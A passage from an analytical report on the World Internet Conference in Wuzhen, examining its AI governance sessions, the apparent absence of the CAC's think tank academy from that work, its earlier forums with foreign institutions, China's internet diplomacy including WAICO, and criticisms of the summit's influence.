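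Some of the committee's leaders were aware of the general problem. *开放协作托举人工智能普惠发展* (2026), in the state-run Economic Daily, reported Wang Jian's reminder that open source does not mean unlimited. Zeng warned at the summit that current models are prone to misalignment and harmful output, and that they pose hidden dangers in education, mental health and robotics. He wanted even developing countries with little computing power to set up risk assessment.

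The case for openness is partly about cost. *携手构建全球人工智能开源生态* (2026), a commentary for the website of the party journal *Qiushi*, argues that small companies in poor countries cannot afford to train a large model or to pay for closed ones over the long term. *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026), a Xinhua report, describes a Ugandan system called Sunflower that gives farmers advice in local languages. Its developer, Ernest Mwebaze, chose Alibaba's open model Qwen because it was cheaper, easier to adapt and better at Ugandan languages.

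The *Qiushi* commentator also accuses certain countries of technological hegemony, and certain companies of shutting out competitors with broad regional restrictions in their user agreements. There is a commercial interest in recommending open source too, because Alibaba helped to found the organization that recommended it and distributes its own Qwen models that way. The company counts more than four billion downloads of those models, and its chairman, Joseph Tsai, praised open source in a keynote.

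### The AI sessions and their hosts

Ten of the 27 sub-forums in 2026 had AI or a related word in their names, by Xu's count, and six dealt directly with governance. The yearly forum on AI innovation and governance is closest to the committee's safety work. *Academician ZHU Jiaojun Delivers Keynote Speech at Wuzhen Summit* (2025), the Institute of Applied Ecology's notice about a forest ecologist who spoke at the 2025 forum, lists the WIC as organizer and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhongguancun Laboratory, a Beijing research laboratory, as co-hosts. At that forum, a former UN under-secretary-general and a Red Cross official gave remarks, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent presented their latest work, and the committee released its safety report. Xu describes the 2026 edition as a discussion of large models, agents, smart devices and robots, but does not name its hosts.

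The "Wuzhen Dialogue on AI" was part of the 2026 summit's main forum, so it came under the WIC, the summit's host. Heads of technology companies and developers of open-source models discussed open source, artificial general intelligence and security. People's Daily announced the dialogue's 2025 forerunner, the "Six Little Dragons" dialogue, in *特色活动助力全球互联网发展与治理* (2025). The "Six Little Dragons" are a group of Hangzhou start-ups that includes DeepSeek.

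Ministerial-level officials from nearly 20 countries also met at the 2026 summit to discuss "people-centered" AI and international cooperation. Science and Technology Daily does not name the meeting's host or report any text that the officials agreed on.

The CAC co-hosted the law forum on 4 November 2026 in its own name. Guangming Online's *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会网络法治论坛举行* (2026) lists Beijing Normal University and the Shanghai High People's Court as the other two hosts. Yang Jianwen, a CAC deputy director, gave an address, and guests from Brazil and Laos gave keynotes.

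This forum dealt with harms that courts already see. Guangming Online's *法治护航智能向善 全球共绘AI治理新图景* (2026) mentions voice robots used to defraud people of tens of millions of yuan, and a complaint from Tencent's Zhang Yanan that AI-made imitations of a video can appear before the original is finished. Yu Jihong, the university's president, called for rules on who is liable when an autonomous agent makes a decision. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor there, wanted China to move from "soft law" such as guidelines to a mix of soft and binding law. His suggestion goes further than anything in the 2023 consensus, but it was not a decision of the forum.

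### Looking for the academy

CACS does not appear in the 2023 working group, among the committee's chairs and vice-chairs, or among the contributors to the 2025 safety report. It is also absent from the lists of members and invited experts for the safety program (World Internet Conference, 2025) and the standards program (World Internet Conference, 2025). Another page names eight more experts, apparently advisers, none of them from the academy (World Internet Conference, 2025). CACS did not host or co-host any of the AI sessions whose hosts are known, and the reports on those sessions do not mention a speaker from it.

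Other bodies under the CAC do take part. CNNIC, the domain registry, is a member of the safety program, and one of its staff contributed to the 2025 report. This gave the regulator a connection to the work that did not go through its think tank.

Similar names make it easy to credit the academy with other bodies' work. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) co-hosted the 2025 forum and employs Zeng, and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) supplied several experts. CAICT is also an "academy" and has the best claim to be the conference's regular drafter on AI. One of its researchers, Hu Naying, edited the 2023 report, contributed to the 2025 safety report and commented on the 2026 summit in *让AI走向开放，让治理跟上发展* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Hu thought that bodies like the ITU should produce technical norms, while Wuzhen brings different parties together and builds agreement, which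 is an accurate description of what the WIC's AI documents can do.

The academy could still have had a role that the published lists do not show. The lists omit the industry program and most of the committee's 190 or more members, and it is not known who drafted the 2026 initiative. Someone with more than one affiliation, as Shen Yi of Fudan had, might also appear on a WIC list under only a university's name.

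## Forums with foreign institutions and the academy's place in internet diplomacy

The academy has no visible part in the WIC's AI work, but it has brought foreign researchers to Wuzhen. The best-documented case is the International High-Level Think Tank Forum on the Internet, which the academy hosted at the 2021 summit with the University of Edinburgh, Japan's WIDE Project (a research group founded by the internet pioneer Jun Murai) and Fundação Getúlio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university and think tank. No later edition is on record, and the WIC has since set up its own think tank network.

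### The think tank forum, 2016 to 2021

The WIC first held a think tank forum on 17 November 2016. According to China Daily's *International High-Level Think-Tank Forum on Internet held in Wuzhen* (2016), thirteen guests spoke in the morning, including John Thornton, co-chairman of the Brookings Institution in Washington. The academy and Brookings then held a closed-door "China-US think tank dialogue", and a third session brought together Chinese and Arab think tanks. An official from the Development Research Center, a think tank under China's cabinet, chaired the forum, so the academy took part but may not have hosted it.

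The forum also ran in 2019. In *Think tanks should promote cooperation, learning and exchanges*, Zheng (2019) reports speeches by CAC vice-minister Sheng Ronghua and by guests from Brookings, the Berggruen Institute in California and Russia's Safe Internet League. Sheng wanted more joint research and exchange visits. Li Cheng of Brookings said competition between the United States and China was inevitable but conflict was not. Zheng does not say who hosted the forum.

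The World Internet Conference names the academy as host of the 2021 forum, which took place on the afternoon of 27 September, partly online, under the theme "Global Landscape and Order in the Digital Era". Its two topics were what think tanks could do in the digital era and what they could do in international cooperation after the pandemic. The agenda published by CyberBRICS, a research project at FGV, lists 21 speakers, 12 of them from institutions outside China. The 12 included John Allen, then president of Brookings, Murai, FGV's Luca Belli, the French cybersecurity scholar Frederick Douzet, and a representative of Kaspersky.

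The forum had 21 speakers in three hours, which left each less than nine minutes, even before counting the opening address, closing remarks and discussion. A CAC official opened the forum, and the academy's president, Xia Xueping, closed it. The academy's vice-president, Li Yuxiao, co-moderated both sessions with a foreign partner. The announced aim was to contribute "more wisdom" to Xi's community with a shared future in cyberspace. The foreign partners lent their names to an event with that aim, but they did not necessarily agree with Xi's formula.

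The think tank forum is missing from the full programme for 2022, the first summit after the WIC became an organization (World Internet Conference's *Schedule on Nov 8* (2022)). That year the academy had only its usual press conference for the blue books, on the afternoon of 9 November. The pandemic might explain the forum's absence that year. The hosts of many later sub-forums are unknown, so it could have returned under another name.

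### At the Internet Governance Forum

The academy also appeared at the 2018 IGF in Paris, where Li Yuxiao moderated a session that the CAC organized. The session's stated purpose included sharing China's achievements and policies, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Technological Innovation and Internet Governance Rules* (2018). The forum's *IGF 2018 Long Report* (2018) lists Li as vice-president of the academy and coordinator of the WIC's High-level Advisory Council.

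Li's second title indicates that, in 2018 at least, a senior member of the academy coordinated the council that approved the conference's texts. In the week before the Paris session, the council had approved the summit's closing document, the *Wuzhen Outlook 2018*. It had also reviewed and approved a report on world internet development in 2016, according to Wuhan University's *Professor Huang Zhixiong Assisted in Wuzhen World Internet Conference* (2018). The coordinator's duties are unclear, and it would be a stretch to say that Li wrote those texts.

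In 2023 the academy and the CAC's Bureau of International Cooperation held an open forum at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in Kyoto. *Open Forum #22 Jointly Share the Responsibilities in the Digital Era* (2023), the IGF's transcript from live captions, has many errors, but most of the speakers' positions are clear.

Qi Xiaoxia, who headed the bureau, spoke first. She called for respect for cyber sovereignty and for each country's right to choose its own model of governance, and said the United Nations should be the "main channel" for governing cyberspace. She also said companies, technical communities and individual citizens should have a role in drafting norms, an approach she called "multilateral participation and multiparty participation". China's official position therefore includes non-state groups, but not as the equals of governments.

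Xuan Xingzhang, a vice-president of the academy, mostly repeated Qi's themes. He added that think tanks should carry out joint research, clear up misunderstandings between countries and help make rules. Ren Xianliang, the WIC's secretary-general, then invited everyone to Wuzhen.

The foreign speakers' views varied more. Veni Markovski is a vice-president of ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. He said that the multistakeholder approach had solved every problem that had arisen on the internet. That is too strong, since spam and online fraud persist, but he was directly defending the rival model at a session that the CAC had organized.

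Wolfgang Kleinwächter of the University of Aarhus gave the more careful argument. He divided the internet into layers. At the bottom are the technical protocols, which work only if everybody uses the same ones. At the top are applications, where there are 193 national jurisdictions and a single global regime is unrealistic. He worried that governments would extend national jurisdiction down to the technical layer and so break up the network. On this view, a state can regulate a social media company within its borders without much harm to anyone else's connection, but controlling addressing or protocols could do serious harm to connections elsewhere. Qi's appeal to sovereignty did not distinguish between regulating applications and controlling the technical layer.

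The moderator closed the session for lack of time, so the speakers did not debate any of this. Murai and Belli both spoke, which shows that two of the academy's partners from 2021 were still in contact with it. Belli said that the academy had prepared a book containing some of his project's research, and that hard copies had reached his office in Rio that morning. He did not name the book, and it may not have been a blue book, but this is a rare case in which a foreign contributor to one of the academy's publications can be identified.

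### The Think Tank Cooperation Program

The WIC launched its Think Tank Cooperation Program at the 2024 summit, with 60 members from Europe and Asia (World Internet Conference). The program uses "think tank" broadly to include companies, universities and associations. It organizes joint research, visits and seminars, much as Sheng had suggested in 2019.

The WIC's secretariat, not the academy, appears to run the program. At a seminar in November 2025, the director of the WIC's Development and Research Department reported on the year's work, and "a representative of WIC" promised to use the members' suggestions in the plan for 2026 (World Internet Conference (2025)).

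Whether the academy is a member is harder to tell, because the WIC's notices do not list all 60 members. The WIC says about 25 institutes presented at a symposium in Beijing in December 2024. More than half were corporate research units, such as those of Tencent, Lenovo and the note-taking company Yinxiang Biji. The academy is not among those named, nor is it among the speakers at the launch or the 2025 seminar.

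Other institutions have written the program's known reports. Members released 13 in 2025. Wuhan University and the research arms of China's three state telecom operators wrote those from a July forum in Quanzhou, on subjects such as humanoid robots and antitrust law (World Internet Conference). The program's joint report on digital infrastructure came out at Wuzhen that November, where an official from CAICT presented it (World Internet Conference). The program also sent a delegation to Germany to meet acatech, the national academy of engineering.

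The WIC added a funding scheme in 2026. According to People's Daily's round-up of the summit, it will support research, events and publishing that promote a "community with a shared future in cyberspace". The academy has done all three for Wuzhen. The scheme could fund the academy, but it could just as easily give the WIC more reason to use other organisations for this work.

### Who hosts the other sessions

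Chinese ministries, universities and technical bodies have long hosted sub-forums, so the academy was never the only research institute on the programme. Hosts of non-AI sessions appear in notices by Wuhan University for 2018 and the World Internet Conference (2021), in Renmin University of China's *RUC Co-organizes the 2024 World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit*, and in Li Zhuoning's reports from 2026.

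| Year | Subject | Hosts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | International rules in cyberspace | Wuhan University, China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences | Wuhan University |
| 2021 | Belt and Road | National Development and Reform Commission, Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs | World Internet Conference |
| 2024 | Financial technology | Renmin University of China | Renmin University of China |
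| 2026 | Cybersecurity | CNCERT, Zhongguancun Laboratory | Li Zhuoning |
| 2026 | Global Governance Initiative | CAC, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Li Zhuoning |
| 2026 | Data governance | CAC, World Data Organization, National Data Group | Li Zhuoning |

The three hosts of the 2018 session also wrote *Network Sovereignty* (2019), the World Internet Conference's paper on its central doctrine. The choice of these three over the CAC's own think tank may have been deliberate, since a paper by two research institutes and a university looks more like scholarship than one by an arm of the regulator.

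The 2026 sessions had a fair number of foreign participants. Representatives of the national cybersecurity agencies of Ghana and Thailand, Ethiopia's emergency response centre, and APNIC, the registry that distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific, spoke at CNCERT's forum. The forum on the Global Governance Initiative had speakers from the Red Cross and the Geneva Internet Platform. The CAC could evidently attract foreign speakers without having its think tank host them.

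### The division of labour in Chinese diplomacy

The CAC provides the doctrine and much of the staff for China's internet diplomacy. Its international bureau ran the IGF sessions, and its deputy directors speak at Wuzhen. The cabinet issues broader statements. Two days before the 2022 summit, the State Council Information Office published a white paper on the community with a shared future in cyberspace. The first of its ten proposals is respect for cyber sovereignty. Qi recommended the white paper to her audience in Kyoto.

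The foreign ministry deals with formal commitments between states. It sent the director of its arms control department to the 2018 session on international rules. On 16 July 2026, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed for China when 29 countries agreed to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body with headquarters in Shanghai. WAICO's purpose is to promote international cooperation on AI and its governance.

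Unlike the WIC, WAICO has states as members and is founded on a treaty. Its founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026). Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, and in August the organization was still settling its leadership (SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026)). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that deputy prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan signed in person.

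WAICO stands outside the UN system, which is in some tension with what Qi said in Kyoto, since China wants the UN to be the main channel for cyberspace. China can answer that the agreement upholds the UN Charter and that the UN secretary-general attended the signing. Governments seeking commitments on AI will probably go to Shanghai, while the WIC in Wuzhen remains a place for speeches, research reports and trade.

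Neither the IGF nor the Wuzhen summit can make binding decisions, but they differ in who runs them. The IGF works under a UN mandate and moves between host countries, and the CAC is one of its many organizers. France hosted it in 2018, and the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2018 主席总结* (2018) describes it as a multistakeholder platform. The Wuzhen summit always takes place in the same Chinese town, and the head of China's regulator chairs its organization.

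### The dispute over Wuzhen

Much of the criticism goes back to the first summit in 2014, when the organizers circulated a draft declaration at midnight and gave guests until 8 a.m. to suggest changes. DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, suggested in *China's World Internet Conference Struggles to Live Up to Its Name* (2018) that this might have ruined the conference's chances of real international engagement. The draft was much closer to China's official position than to a compromise between different views.

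DigiChina also noted that the United States had sent only junior embassy staff and the European Commission only mid-level officials, while Russia sent its prime minister in 2015. Western companies were more willing to send their leaders, and the heads of Apple, Google and Cisco all attended in 2017. But supporters of the multistakeholder and state-led models hardly engaged with each other. DigiChina did find some value in a yearly closed-door session where a senior CAC official listened to foreign complaints about the Cybersecurity Law. This session may have made attending worthwhile for companies with business in China.

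A related criticism is that Chinese think tanks exist partly to build "discourse power" (话语权), the ability to set the terms in which others discuss an issue. In guidelines issued in January 2015, the party and the State Council publicly asked think tanks to help increase it. By this standard, a forum succeeds when foreign scholars discuss internet policy under Xi's slogan, whether or not they like it. The 2021 forum fits that description well, but Kyoto fits it less well because the academy shared a platform with people who openly defended the other model.

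Chinese officials reply that the Wuzhen summit lets countries with little influence elsewhere be heard. Ren said after the 2026 summit that the WIC would contribute to fairness, justice and openness in cyberspace. Some foreign guests agree. Nahima Díaz, who heads Nicaragua's telecommunications regulator, called the conference an important platform for dialogue and consensus, according to People's Daily. Nii Quaynor, a Ghanaian internet pioneer, said in a report on the 2024 summit that its exchanges between governments, companies and researchers were timely. Quaynor's support probably means more, since Nicaragua's government has its own reasons to favor a doctrine of non-interference. The WIC also listed the UN's economic department and the ITU as supporters of the 2022 summit (World Internet Conference (2022)).

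The magazine 中国网信 (China Cyberspace), which the academy reportedly publishes, supports the official case without reservation. Its article on the 2026 summit, *在乌镇，看见数智未来*, describes China's choice of open source as clear and firm, and envisions a new picture of cyberspace spreading from Wuzhen to the world. The article covers the summit's themes but mentions no disagreement among the guests.

As evidence of international support, the organizers usually cite attendance figures. The early figures come from Wuhan University and from DigiChina's *Wuzhen Initiative*, a translation of a text from the 2015 summit. The World Internet Conference's *2022 Wuzhen Summit* (2023) gives the 2022 figure.

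| Summit | Participants | Countries and regions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | more than 2,000 | more than 120 | DigiChina |
| 2016 | more than 1,600 | more than 110 | Wuhan University |
| 2018 | about 1,500 | 76 | World Internet Conference |
| 2022 | more than 2,100, including online | more than 120 | World Internet Conference |
| 2026 | about 1,800 | 138 | People's Daily |

The number of participants has not grown since 2015, though they now come from more countries. The 2018 figure of 76 countries may include only those that sent government delegates, so the apparent increase since then is unreliable. The totals count ministers, students and local diplomats alike. They show that the organizers can attract people from most of the world to Wuzhen, which is a real achievement, but they don't measure whether those people accept cyber sovereignty.

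### Evidence of influence

Good evidence that Wuzhen had influenced an outside rule would be a law, treaty or UN text that adopted its wording, with some sign that the wording came from Wuzhen. The closest case is from 2017, when representatives of Egypt, Laos, Saudi Arabia, Serbia, Thailand, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates endorsed an initiative on the digital economy along the Belt and Road. The document promised better connectivity and the free flow of data, but DigiChina called it vague, and the press conference that launched it looked hastily arranged.

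WAICO's founding agreement commits members to "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit" and to a people-centred approach. Both phrases are standard terms in Chinese diplomacy that the foreign ministry did not need to get from the Wuzhen conference, though speakers there have used them for years. A common source in Beijing explains the shared wording better than the conference's influence does.

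Smaller results are easier to trace. At the 2026 data forum, the World Data Organization signed a memorandum with the DONA Foundation, which works on identifiers for digital objects. The WIC's 2023 consensus on generative AI also appeared in a workshop proposal at the IGF. The academy had no known part in either. No treaty, UN resolution or foreign law is known to draw on any of the academy's forums, and the content of its closed 2016 talks with Brookings remains private. The only written result that can be traced to its foreign contacts is in the academy's own book, which included Belli's research from Brazil.
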